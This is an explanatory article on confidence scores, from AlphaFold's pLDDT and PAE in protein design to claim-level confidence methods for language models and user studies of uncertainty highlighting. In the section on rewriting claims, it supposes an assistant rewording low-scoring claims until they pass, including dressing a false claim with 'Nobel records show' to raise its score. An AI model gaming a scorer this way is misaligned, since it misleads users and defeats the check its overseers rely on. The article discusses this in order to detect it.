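DeepMind used AlphaFold's confidence in its own predictions to select some of AlphaFold's training data. Demis Hassabis described the process in Ezra Klein's interview *A.I. Could Solve Some of Humanity’s Hardest Problems. It Already Has* (2023). An early version of AlphaFold predicted about a million structures and estimated its confidence in each. DeepMind added the best 300,000 or so to the experimental structures, which made a training set of about half a million.

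More than half of the structures in that set were therefore predictions. Any mistakes the early version had made with high confidence could enter the set as if they were correct. Retraining could then strengthen those mistakes, and nobody could detect this from the system's confidence scores. But DeepMind kept the experimental structures in the set, and biologists kept publishing new structures on which to test the final system. Those tests showed that its predictions were highly accurate.

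### Filtering designed proteins

Protein designers start with a shape or function and look for a sequence that will produce it. They can then run that sequence through AlphaFold and make the protein only if AlphaFold predicts the intended shape with high confidence. Jumper told MIT Technology Review that this can make design about ten times faster.

Bennett, Coventry and colleagues (2023), in *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning*, measured the effect on binders, small proteins designed to attach to a chosen target. A binder can fail because it doesn't fold into the planned shape, or because it folds correctly but doesn't attach. The team first analysed about a million designs that a laboratory had already tested. pLDDT helped to identify the successful ones, but the average PAE between the binder and its target predicted success best. Success rates rose sharply when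 that average was below 10 Å.

The team then designed binders for four new targets, generating about two million designs for each. They selected about 15,000 per target with the older physics-based filters and about 5,000 with AlphaFold's PAE and some other measures. They made all the selected designs and tested them on the surface of yeast cells.

The success rate was 8 times higher among the AlphaFold-filtered designs for one target and 30 times higher for another. For the other two targets, only the AlphaFold-filtered designs included any binders. Neither method found a binder for a second site on one of the targets. The exact ratios are uncertain because each target yielded only 1 to 17 binders.

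Even among designs that passed the AlphaFold filter, success rates stayed below 1 percent. The filter mainly saves laboratory work, because a tenfold higher success rate means making about a tenth as many proteins for each binder found. However, the filter adds computing time. Each AlphaFold check took about 30 seconds on a graphics processor, and only 2.3 percent of designs passed, so finding one that passed took about 22 minutes.

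Garcia, Dixit and Rocklin (2026), in *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success*, studied a simpler task, designing a single protein that folds on its own. They collected 614 designs from 11 studies that had not used AlphaFold and left out 44 whose structures were already known. A design counted as successful if bacteria produced it in soluble form, it stayed a single chain, and it had the intended mix of helices and strands.

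The AUC for separating successful designs from failures ranged from 0.60 for AlphaFold 3's pLDDT to 0.72 for ESMFold's. Keeping the half of the designs with the best AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold scores raised the success rate from 39 to 57 percent. This implies a success rate of about 21 percent in the discarded half, which would have contained more than a quarter of all the successful designs.

No single pLDDT cut-off worked across different shapes, because failed designs with an easily predicted shape often scored higher than successful designs with a difficult one. Most of the failures were due to proteins clumping together or not dissolving, which AlphaFold was not trained to predict.

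### Sequences optimized for high confidence

Designers can also use AlphaFold's confidence scores to create sequences. In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) started with random sequences and changed them over hundreds of steps, guided by pLDDT, pTM and a measure of symmetry. They aimed to design proteins whose copies would join into symmetrical groups.

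The team selected 150 designs with a pLDDT above 70 and a pTM above 0.7, and tried to produce them in bacteria. Almost none gave a significant amount of soluble protein. Of the few that were slightly soluble, none had both the expected number of copies per group and the expected mix of helices and strands.

The predicted shapes were usable. Wicky and colleagues kept the backbones and replaced the sequences using ProteinMPNN, a program that proposes sequences for a given backbone. They tested 96 new designs, and bacteria produced 71 in large amounts. The median yield was 247 milligrams per liter, compared with 9 for the original sequences. At least 21 designs had the right number of copies in solution. Crystal structures of seven designs closely matched the predicted shapes.

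A second prediction program could have exposed the problem. An updated version of RoseTTAFold confidently predicted the intended structure for almost all of the ProteinMPNN sequences, but failed to do so for most of the original ones. The original sequences appear to have suited weaknesses specific to AlphaFold.

In *Designing novel solenoid proteins with in silico evolution*, Pretorius, Nikov and colleagues (2025) optimized sequences for high pLDDT and for the coiled, repeating shape of a solenoid protein. The results had unusually many cysteines, water-repelling amino acids on the surface and water-attracting ones inside. Proteins that dissolve well in water normally have the opposite arrangement.

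They also replaced the sequences using ProteinMPNN, then selected 24 designs that all five AlphaFold models gave a pLDDT above 80. Five of the six designs made of helices worked, but none of the 12 made of strands or the six that combined the two did. Average pLDDT did not differ significantly between the successes and the failures. Because every design already had a high score, the scores could do little to distinguish them.

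### Why a useful filter can be a poor target

When designers use AlphaFold as a filter, they apply it to designs that another method has already produced. A bad design passes only if AlphaFold happens to overrate it. When designers instead search for high scores, they favor changes that raise the score at each step, whether those changes improve the protein or exploit an error in AlphaFold.

Suppose AlphaFold gives a high score to one in every 100 bad designs. As a filter, it would reject about 297 out of 300 bad designs. But a program that tried up to 300 variants of one bad design, stopping at the first high score, would have a 95 percent chance of finding one, assuming that all the variants were bad and the errors were independent. With up to 48 tries, the chance would be 38 percent. Wicky and colleagues argue that checking a few dozen sequences for each backbone made this problem less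 likely than the hundreds of steps in the original search did. A real search can also build on earlier improvements, so it may find a bad design with a high score faster than random tries would.

Someone who filters two million designs down to the ten with the highest scores will also tend to pick designs whose AlphaFold scores are too high. This effect is usually weaker than in a direct search for high scores, because the designs were not adjusted to raise their scores.

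### Rewriting a claim until it passes

In their interview, Klein and Hassabis also discussed letting chatbot users set a confidence threshold. Suppose a user sets it at 85 percent for the answer about Rosalind Franklin. If the assistant deleted every claim below the threshold, it would remove the false one about the Nobel committee, which scored 80, but also the true one about Gosling's photograph, which scored 70.

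The assistant might instead rewrite each low-scoring claim until it passed. It could change the last sentence to "The committee did not give Franklin the prize in 1962", which is true but doesn't explain why. Or it could write "Nobel records show that the committee considered Franklin in 1962 and chose three other scientists". That is still false, but the mention of records might raise the score.

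Training an assistant to produce high-scoring claims might make it more accurate, but might also teach it to make safe, empty statements or use wording that the scorer overrates. To detect this, the developer could check a sample of claims against reliable sources, or use a second scorer that was not used in training, much as RoseTTAFold exposed sequences that suited only AlphaFold. The second scorer would be less useful if it had the same weaknesses as the first, or if the developer later trained the assistant to score well on it too.

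## Computing a confidence score for each claim

An assistant needs a confidence score for every claim to mark the doubtful ones. A program first splits the answer into claims, and a scoring method then rates each one. The score can come from token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, asking the model how sure it is, or a small detector trained on the model's internal states.

### Splitting an answer into claims

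A language model usually does the splitting. Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each answer as claims of at most 15 words, with names in place of pronouns. For the answer about Rosalind Franklin, such instructions might give this list:

1. Rosalind Franklin was born in London.
2. Rosalind Franklin was born in 1920.
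3. Raymond Gosling took Photograph 51 in 1952.
4. Watson, Crick and Wilkins received the Nobel Prize in 1962.
5. The Nobel committee considered Rosalind Franklin for the 1962 prize.
6. The Nobel committee passed over Rosalind Franklin in 1962.

Four of the six claims (67 percent) are true. Another program might split claim 4 into three claims, one for each scientist, and merge claims 5 and 6. Six of the seven claims (86 percent) would then be true, although the answer is the same.

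Splitting an answer too finely can lose the fact that needs checking. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives the example of "James was born in 1998", which a bad split turns into "James was born" and "1998 exists". According to *MedScore* (2025), splitting a medical answer can drop a condition that the advice depends on. Near-duplicate claims also distort an answer's overall score because they count more than once.

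Some sentences are ambiguous even in context. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) criticizes a method that makes the language model resolve the ambiguity from its own knowledge, because this can add errors that were not in the answer.

Outright mistakes in extracting claims from an answer are rare when the instructions are clear. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) checked 410 extracted claims from 15 answers by hand. Only one misstated the answer, 13 made no sense without the surrounding text, and three other claims had not been extracted.

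### Scoring by token probability

Multiplying a claim's token probabilities penalizes long wordings, so Abbasli and colleagues use the geometric mean for models that reveal these probabilities:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

A ten-token claim and a twenty-token claim now both score 90 percent if each token has a probability of 90 percent. The table applies the formula to two sentences from the Franklin answer. All the probabilities are invented, and each word counts as one token.

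| Sentence, with invented probabilities in percent | Score |
|---|---|
| Raymond (30) Gosling (95) took (50) Photograph (90) 51 (99) in (60) 1952 (50) | 63% |
| The (70) committee (60) considered (50) Franklin (90) that (60) year (98) and (70) passed (60) her (95) over (99) | 73% |

The false sentence scores higher than the true one. The correct date gets only 50 percent because the model could also have written "May 1952". The sentence about the committee uses common words in a familiar order. If many texts in the training data say that the committee snubbed Franklin, the model will also assign that claim a high probability, even though it is false.

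Averaging can also hide the model's uncertainty about the token that matters most. Suppose a claim has ten tokens, and the model gave the date token a probability of only 10 percent but every other token 95 percent. The claim still scores 76 percent.

### Scoring by agreement between repeated answers

Sampling consistency avoids some of these problems because it compares meanings instead of wordings. The procedure is as follows:

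1. Ask the model the same question several more times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens.
2. Check whether each new answer supports the claim, contradicts it or does not mention it.
3. Calculate the share of answers that support the claim.

Another language model, or a smaller program trained to detect when one text implies another, can do the second step. Here is an invented result for ten more answers about Franklin.

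| Claim | Support | Contradict | Silent | Score if silence counts against it | Score if silence is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gosling took Photograph 51 in 1952 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 60% | 86% |
| The committee considered Franklin for the 1962 prize | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% | 56% |

"May 1952" and "1952" now count as agreement, and the true claim ranks above the false one. The size of the gap depends on how the developer chooses to score answers that don't mention a claim. An answer may leave out Gosling because the fact is doubtful or because it is a side issue.

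If nine of the ten answers had repeated the story about the committee, the false claim would have scored 90 percent. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls this a self-consistent error. Larger models make fewer errors that vary between answers, but their self-consistent errors are about as common or more common. All four types of detection method tested had great difficulty detecting them. But different models often repeat different errors, and adding evidence from a second model's internal states helped considerably.

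A model can also repeat an error because each answer builds on the same wrong start. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes a model that got a historical figure's profession wrong and then invented a life story to match. When the model wrote the biography repeatedly, the versions agreed closely. When the researchers asked about the profession in a separate session, the answers varied, which revealed the model's uncertainty. Their method therefore combines agreement between long answers with answers to short questions about each claim.

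### A comparison of methods on long answers

Bouchard and colleagues compared methods that need only a model's text, not its token probabilities. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick on 500 requests for biographies and 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For each prompt, each model wrote one answer to be scored and ten more for comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked each claim against the matching Wikipedia article.

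The table gives the range of AUC across the five models, using the best version of each method for each model.

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Share of repeated answers that imply the claim | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Network linking claims to the answers that imply them | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Turning the claim into a question and asking it repeatedly | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
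| Asking the model for its confidence in the claim | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 |

The simplest method did about as well as the network, which needs many more calls to a language model. Using five repeated answers worked nearly as well as using ten.

Asking separate questions worked poorly here, unlike in the example from Fan and colleagues, partly because small claims are hard to turn into good questions. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". If asked for her profession, a model could correctly answer "comedian" one time and "writer" the next, and the method would count the difference as doubt. The more direct question, "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?", gives the answer away.

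The team measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). It is calculated by grouping claims by score and averaging the gaps between each group's average score and its share of true claims, with larger groups given more weight. For the simplest method on biographies, the ECE was 0.10 to 0.15, so its scores were typically off by 10 to 15 percentage points. PageRank, one version of the network method, ranked claims in the same biographies fairly well, with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.77, but its ECE was 0.63 to 0.78. PageRank divides a total of 1 among all the claims and answers in the network, so even the best-supported claim gets a score near zero.

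Deleting the lower-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographical claims raised the share that were true from 72 percent to about 90 percent. If there were 100 claims, 72 would be true, and the deletion would keep about 45 of those and remove the other 27, more than a third.

These results may be too favorable for obscure subjects, because the science and geography questions covered the topics with the longest Wikipedia articles.

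### Asking the model how sure it is

Verbalized confidence takes one extra request and works with any model. In most tests on recent models, the model states its confidence in a whole answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25 percent would get about 0.19.

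Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103, where lower is better. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. So the best models can give useful confidence figures, but a recent model won't necessarily do so.

Models' stated confidence is less reliable in harder conditions. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six laboratories, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the condition with buried evidence, the models stated a confidence of 80 or more out of 100 for 72 percent of their wrong answers, and below 50 for only 9 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers scores between 90 and 100, so the scores are little help in ranking them. Fable 5's scores were more spread out.

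Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute hallucinations to the way developers train and grade models. Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that expresses uncertainty.

### Well calibrated on trivia, badly calibrated on misconceptions

Abbasli and colleagues combined agreement between answers with a second signal, which was stated confidence for closed models and token probability for open ones:

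confidence = α × agreement + (1 − α) × second signal

The researchers chose the weight α separately for each model and dataset where they had spare questions for tuning. Their framework can also rescale the scores using questions with known answers. They tested six models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

For GPT-4o on TriviaQA, the score had an ECE of only 0.006 and an AUC of 0.62. A simpler score, based on the probability of the whole answer, had an ECE of 0.090 and an AUC of 0.77. The first score is therefore better for estimating how many answers are wrong, while the simpler one is better for identifying them.

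On TruthfulQA, GPT-4o's ECE rose to 0.412. The AUC was 0.37, worse than chance, so wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Part of the change may come from how the two signals were weighted, because the TriviaQA result used only agreement and the TruthfulQA result used only stated confidence. But misconceptions are hard for both signals, since a model that has learned a popular error may repeat it and state high confidence in it.

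Cross-examination, in which a language model asks follow-up questions to expose contradictions, reduced the ECE on TruthfulQA to 0.112, but the AUC was still only 0.41. Abbasli and colleagues conclude that answers to questions like TruthfulQA's require active checking, for example against outside sources.

### Detectors trained on internal states

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token it processes. Researchers can train a small extra network, called a probe, to estimate from these numbers whether the text is wrong. AlphaFold 2's confidence head works in much the same way, so a probe is the closest counterpart to pLDDT among the four scoring methods.

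Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SpanUQ*, trained a probe that finds the spans in an answer that each express one piece of information, and gives each an uncertainty score. To make the training data, they generated one main answer and 20 random ones for each prompt. A language model split the main answer into claims and judged whether each random answer supported, contradicted or did not mention them. The target for each span was

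uncertainty = contradicting answers / (supporting + contradicting answers)

In the invented example above, the claim about the committee would get 4 / 9, or 0.44. Once trained, the probe estimates this figure from a single answer, which makes it 10 to 20 times faster than repeated sampling.

The team tested it on four Qwen3 models and Mistral-7B, using a separate probe for each. The probes predicted which spans most random answers would contradict, with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.94. A score based on token probabilities reached 0.57 to 0.60, and verbalized confidence reached 0.50 to 0.60. The probe for Qwen3-14B had an ECE of 0.013.

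These figures measure how well the probe predicts disagreement between answers, the task the team trained it for, but they do not directly measure how well it detects falsehoods. Zhang and colleagues therefore had people judge 2,000 spans, and 18.6 percent were false. At that rate, 1,000 spans would include 186 false ones. The next table shows what would happen if a reader checked the 200 most doubtful of those 1,000 spans.

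| Method used to choose 200 spans | False spans found |
|---|---|
| SpanUQ | 102 |
| Token probabilities | 64 |
| Verbalized confidence | 55 |
| Random choice | 37 |

The probe is clearly the best of these, but almost half of the spans it picks are true, and 84 false ones remain. It also can't learn to detect self-consistent errors from this training data, because a false claim repeated in all 20 answers gets an uncertainty of zero.

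In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on outside evidence instead. The probes detect invented entities, meaning names, dates, citations and similar details. To create the training labels, Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity in long answers by other models and labeled it as supported or not. The simplest probe multiplies each number in a token's hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability. It runs as the model writes, so an assistant could mark a suspicious name before finishing the sentence.

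An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. In "born in 2002", perhaps only "02" is wrong, and averaging the token scores could hide the error.

On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe had an AUC of 0.87. A version that also made small changes to the language model reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, reached 0.71. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 percent of supported entities, the better probe caught 72 percent of the unsupported ones. In an answer with 80 supported entities and 20 unsupported ones, it would flag about 14 of the unsupported ones and 8 of the supported ones.

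The probes also worked almost as well on text from other models, usually losing 0.02 to 0.04 in AUC. Probes on an open model could therefore help score text from closed models, whose internal states outsiders can't read. But the probes did worse on text from larger models, possibly because a larger model gets facts right that a smaller one hasn't learned.

This kind of detector would have difficulty with the claim about the Nobel committee, because the committee, Franklin and the year 1962 are all real and only the connection between them is false. Obeso and colleagues name such errors as their method's main limitation, although Claude sometimes labeled a whole phrase when it couldn't attribute the error to one entity.

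Other researchers have found less benefit from internal states. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that confidence scores based on a model's output detected errors better than probes did in every tested model with more than 410 million parameters. The choice of test can also inflate a detector's score. *PARALLAX* (2026) points out that HaluEval, a common benchmark, puts correct and false answers in the same prompt, so a detector can pick up differences in wording unrelated to the model's uncertainty.

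Developers can also use probes to train a model. *Features as Rewards* (2026) does this, using probes to assess whether the model has corrected or withdrawn an invented entity. Training a model this way carries the same risk as designing proteins for high AlphaFold scores.

### Training a model to score its own claims

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write a list of claims with a confidence next to each. The final answer then includes only claims above a chosen threshold. The training has three stages:

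1. The model learns the format from examples. It then gets rewards for claims that are relevant, possible to check and consistent with its reasoning.
2. The model sees pairs of responses with the same claims but different confidence figures, and learns to prefer the one whose figures fit the evidence better.
3. The model gets rewards for true claims. These rewards do not apply to the tokens that express confidence.

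In the third stage, a true claim adds 0.4 points and a false one subtracts 0.6, so a claim raises the score on average only if it is more than 60 percent likely to be true.

Liu and Wang also tried rewarding truth and calibration together. About 95 percent of the confidence figures ended up above 0.9. As the model learned to make more true claims, it could state high confidence for all of them with little penalty. If 90 percent of claims are true, a model that always states 100 percent confidence loses an average of 0.10 points per claim under the Brier score, compared with 0.09 if it always states 90 percent. Being more careful therefore improves its score by only 0.01 points per claim.

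The joint reward also compared whole answers that contained different claims. Raising the confidence of a true claim from 70 to 100 percent added 0.09 points, while replacing a false claim with a true one, both at 70 percent, added 1.4. Differences in truth therefore affected the reward far more than differences in calibration. The second stage avoids this problem by pairing responses that make the same claims.

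On FactBench, a set of varied factual requests, the three-stage model reached an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for the best joint version and 0.54 for the original model's token probabilities. An AUC of 0.67 still means that when a true claim is paired with a false one, the false one has the higher confidence about a third of the time. The three-stage model's claims were slightly more accurate than the joint version's (84.4 versus 83.9 percent true). In biographies, the share of true claims rose from 46 to 66 percent, but the AUC slipped from 0.69 to 0.68 and the ECE worsened from 0.12 to 0.19.

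### What the scores learn to predict

AlphaFold 2's confidence scores had a ready-made target in lDDT, but the developers of claim scores have had to choose their own.

| System | What the score predicts | Where the training answers come from |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | A residue's lDDT | An experimental structure and a formula |
| Zhang and colleagues | How often other answers contradict a span | 20 answers by the same model, judged by a language model |
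| Obeso and colleagues | Whether an entity lacks support | Web searches by Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Liu and Wang | Whether evidence supports a claim | Retrieved documents, judged by a program |

Experimental structures also involve some interpretation, but two structures of the same protein usually agree closely, and nobody has to decide where a residue begins. To score claims, a developer has to decide what counts as one claim, which source to trust and who judges whether the claim matches the source.

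Measured accuracy depends heavily on the size of the unit being checked. In the comparison by Bouchard and colleagues, 72 percent of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies were correct, but only 46 percent of the sentences were, because one wrong detail can make a whole sentence incorrect.

The source used to check a claim matters most when it has too little information to settle it. Obeso and colleagues counted an entity as invented if the search found too little information, so a true but obscure name could get the same label as a made-up one. Liu and Wang aimed for a confidence of about 50 percent in inconclusive cases. A score trained on Obeso and colleagues' labels would be too low for obscure truths, even if it reproduced those labels perfectly.

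Judges also make mistakes. A person who checked 50 of Claude's labels agreed with 84 percent. In a larger test, Obeso and colleagues inserted 904 errors into text based on Wikipedia, and Claude caught 81 percent but also flagged 16 percent of the unchanged entities. Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o repeat some of Gemini's judgments, and the two models' judgments matched on 89 to 92 percent of claims.

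### Answers that a computer can check

AI assistants differ less from AlphaFold when a computer can check their answers. A multiple-choice question, like those in *ConfidenceBench*, has a fixed answer key, and the answer doesn't need to be split into claims. In mathematics, the program Lean can check every step of a proof written in its language.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unproven conjectures from geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50 percent chance of proving or disproving. The model stated a probability for each conjecture and then tried to settle it. Across the 87 conjectures in the main analysis, the average stated probability was 62 percent, but the model settled only nine, or 10 percent. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have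 received for stating 50 percent every time.

The ranking was better, with an AUC of 0.71. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures with a stated probability of at least 75 percent, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could use these probabilities to decide which conjectures to try first, but not to predict how many the model would settle.

These were forecasts of success, so a score for a finished proof might behave differently. They still show that having a reliable check does not by itself make confidence calibrated. AlphaFold's developers used known structures to train its confidence scores, whereas this study used the proofs only to grade the forecasts afterward.

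Even with Lean, people had to decide what counted as a solution. Khaitan and colleagues dropped eight conjectures that had already been solved and three that were not clear true-or-false questions. They dropped two more because the written questions left out conditions, and the model's answers depended on those omissions. In one, the wording allowed a quantity to be zero, which made the equation trivial. The answers were correct for the questions as written but did not settle the problems mathematicians cared about.

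Lean replaces the judge in checking that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people and language models still have to check that the statement matches the original conjecture. The researchers had one language model translate the formal version back into English and another compare it with the source. This caught two mistakes in earlier drafts, including a missing condition. Some proofs also assume geometric facts that Lean's mathematical library can't yet express.

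## Highlighting doubtful words in code, search and translation

An AUC measures how well a score ranks true claims above false ones, but not whether people make better decisions when they see the score. Researchers have tested this by comparing how people do with text whose doubtful words are highlighted and with plain text. The highlights helped in some experiments but not in others. Much seems to depend on whether they pointed to what the user had to decide.

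### Improbable code and code that needs a change

Programmers often start from code written by a language model and must decide which parts to change. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared highlighting the tokens to which the model had given a low probability with highlighting the tokens that a programmer would probably change or delete.

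The team had OpenAI's Codex model write one solution to each of three short Python exercises. All three contained errors. Nine programmers repaired them, with six working on each exercise, and the team highlighted every token that at least four of the six had edited. For the other kind of highlight, the team set the cut-off at a probability of about 69 percent, which marked roughly the same number of characters.

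Thirty other programmers then corrected the same three solutions, one without highlights and one with each kind. They had 10 minutes per exercise.

| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | n/a | 2.9 | 3.9 |
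| Programmers who ranked it first | 9 | 8 | 13 |

Programmers were significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the probability-based ones. They were also about 40 seconds faster than with plain code, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance, as did their preference for the edit-based version. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit probably made the effect on speed look smaller, since most programmers in the other two conditions never finished.

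In one exercise, converting a number to base 7, Codex's solution added an unwanted "0" to every result. The edit-based highlight marked only that "0", while the probability-based highlights marked correct words such as "class", "if" and "return". A model can often begin the next step of a program in several ways, so it gives each one a low probability even if all of them would work. One programmer said of the probability-based highlights that "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

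The edits show the same pattern. Programmers changed 65 percent of the tokens with an edit-based highlight, and 47 percent of the same tokens without it. For improbable tokens, the figures were 26 and 23 percent, so color alone did little to make people change tokens that looked fine to them.

Vasconcelos and colleagues could make such good edit-based highlights only because other programmers had already repaired the same code. A real tool would have to predict the edits. Programmers rated even these highlights as only neutral for usefulness, partly because the highlights did not show what was wrong. Some programmers may also have trusted them too much. In the base 7 exercise, deleting the "0" was enough to pass the tests, but the program still failed in one special case. Three of the nine programmers with edit-based highlights made this mistake, about the same share as in the other groups,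 but they submitted their code sooner.

### Predicting the edits in new code

In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) tested whether a program can predict edits to unrepaired code. They collected solutions by GPT-4o and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, and ran them against hidden tests. When a solution failed, they had stronger models look for the smallest change that would make it pass. They counted the lines in that change as needing an edit.

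Token probability was a weak guide to which of GPT-4o's lines needed editing, with an AUC of 0.61. Two probes trained on the internal states of Qwen models reading the code reached 0.76 and 0.78. But the probes lost almost all of their advantage when Gros and Devanbu trained them only on other kinds of problems and tested them on tasks from real software projects. Their AUC on those tasks was between 0.63 and 0.66, compared with 0.63 for token probability. Gros and Devanbu did not test their scores on programmers.

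Sometimes the programmer needs to know about a choice that the model made confidently. Programs should store passwords in a scrambled form that is slow to compute, so a thief cannot quickly test millions of guesses. Many programmers use a fast method instead, and a model trained on their code may give that method a high probability, in which case highlighting improbable tokens would miss the problem.

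*HiLDe*, a coding assistant by Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025), therefore combines the model's uncertainty with an estimate of how much each choice matters. A second language model compares the alternatives at each token and assesses whether they would change what the program does. HiLDe highlights only the important choices and shows the alternatives with short explanations.

Eighteen programmers, mostly students, did two tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant that used the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The model tends to write insecure code for these tasks. Solutions written with HiLDe had 31 percent fewer security flaws (an average of 2.7 versus 3.9). Every programmer who did the password task with the ordinary assistant stored passwords insecurely. Programmers took about twice as long to accept a suggestion from HiLDe, 76 seconds compared with 36.

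The experiment can't show how much of this improvement came from the highlights, because the programmers also got the alternatives and explanations. HiLDe also didn't help when programmers overlooked the safest option. In a task about restricting access to files, nobody using HiLDe chose the function that would have closed one well-known loophole.

### Red figures in a car search

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), people had to choose the better of two cars for a delivery service. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length, so each task had a correct answer.

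In the first experiment, 90 people did five of these tasks, either with an ordinary search engine or with a search tool built on GPT-3.5. The first four were routine. In the last, GPT-3.5 tended to give the wrong cargo space for one car, the Toyota 4Runner, because it reported the space with the rear seats up instead of folded down.

| | Ordinary search | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.4 min | 1.6 min |
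| Correct on routine tasks | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the misleading task | 93% | 47% |

The language model halved the time without reducing accuracy on routine tasks, but about half of its users got the misleading task wrong. Nobody who received a wrong answer asked again. The two groups rated their results about equally reliable, which suggests that people had not noticed the error.

The second experiment tested whether color highlights would help. Another 120 people did three tasks with a tool built on GPT-3, an older model whose token probabilities the researchers could read. One group saw plain text, a second saw measurements with a token probability of 50 percent or less highlighted in red, and a third also saw the other measurements highlighted in green.

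All three groups did well on the two routine tasks. On the misleading one, 26 percent of people chose correctly with plain text, 53 percent with red highlights and 58 percent with red and green. With two cars to choose from, random guessing would have given 50 percent. The highlights therefore removed much of the harm done by the wrong figure, but many people still followed it.

The improvement came largely from people who asked follow-up questions. Among those whose first query on the misleading task covered the whole comparison, 15 of 31 with highlights asked a useful follow-up, compared with 2 of 19 without. People with highlights also took somewhat longer. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people with plain text averaged 2.2 queries on this task, while those with red highlights averaged 3.0 and those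 with both colors 3.6.

Token probability worked here, although it had failed in the code experiment. One likely reason is that Spatharioti and colleagues highlighted only measurements. When a model writes a car's cargo space, most of the alternatives are other figures, so a low probability reflects doubt about the fact more than about the wording. The choice of car also depended directly on those figures, and users could check any figure highlighted in red with another query.

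The researchers also set up the experiment in a way that favored the highlights. They gave GPT-3 the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the misleading task, so the wrong figure usually appeared in red and a second query usually corrected it. The experiment shows that people respond to a good warning, but not how often token probabilities would provide one. If the model had given the wrong figure a high probability, the third group would have seen it in green.

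Microsoft's design guidance presents both kinds of highlighting as examples of the same guideline. *Visual uncertainty highlighting* covers the edit-based highlights from the code experiment, and *Uncertainty highlighting* covers the probability-based ones from the search experiment. On both pages, Microsoft warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with their own users.

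### Professional translators

Translators often correct a machine translation instead of translating from scratch. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) studied whether highlighting possible errors helps them. The study involved 42 professionals, 24 of whom did the main editing task. They corrected Italian or Dutch translations of English medical abstracts and social media posts, produced by NLLB, an openly available translation model.

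Each translator worked under one of four conditions:

- **No highlights.**
- **Human edits.** The highlights showed words that at least two of three other professionals had changed in the same translation.
- **Trained detector.** XCOMET, a program trained on errors that people had marked, chose the words.
- **Model uncertainty.** The highlights showed words whose probability varied most when the researchers randomly switched off parts of the translation model.

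None of the highlights made translators consistently faster. Speed varied much more between individual translators than between conditions. On medical texts, two thirds of the translators were slower with highlights than they later were without them, and some took twice as long. On social media posts, two thirds were faster with highlights, some by a factor of three. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators stop to check terminology when a medical term is highlighted, but can quickly fix a problem of style in a post.

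Italian translators changed more of the text with highlights (12 to 16 percent, compared with 5 percent without), while Dutch translators changed less (9 to 11 percent, compared with 14 percent without). Only three people worked under each condition in each language, so these figures could partly reflect individual habits.

Overall quality improved by similar amounts with and without highlights. The researchers had also planted 13 serious errors, such as a statement with its meaning reversed, to test how careful the translators were. Translators with highlights corrected 16 to 20 percent more of these than translators without. The uncertainty method highlighted all 13, but the test probably favored it, because a model is likely to assign a low probability to a word that someone else inserted.

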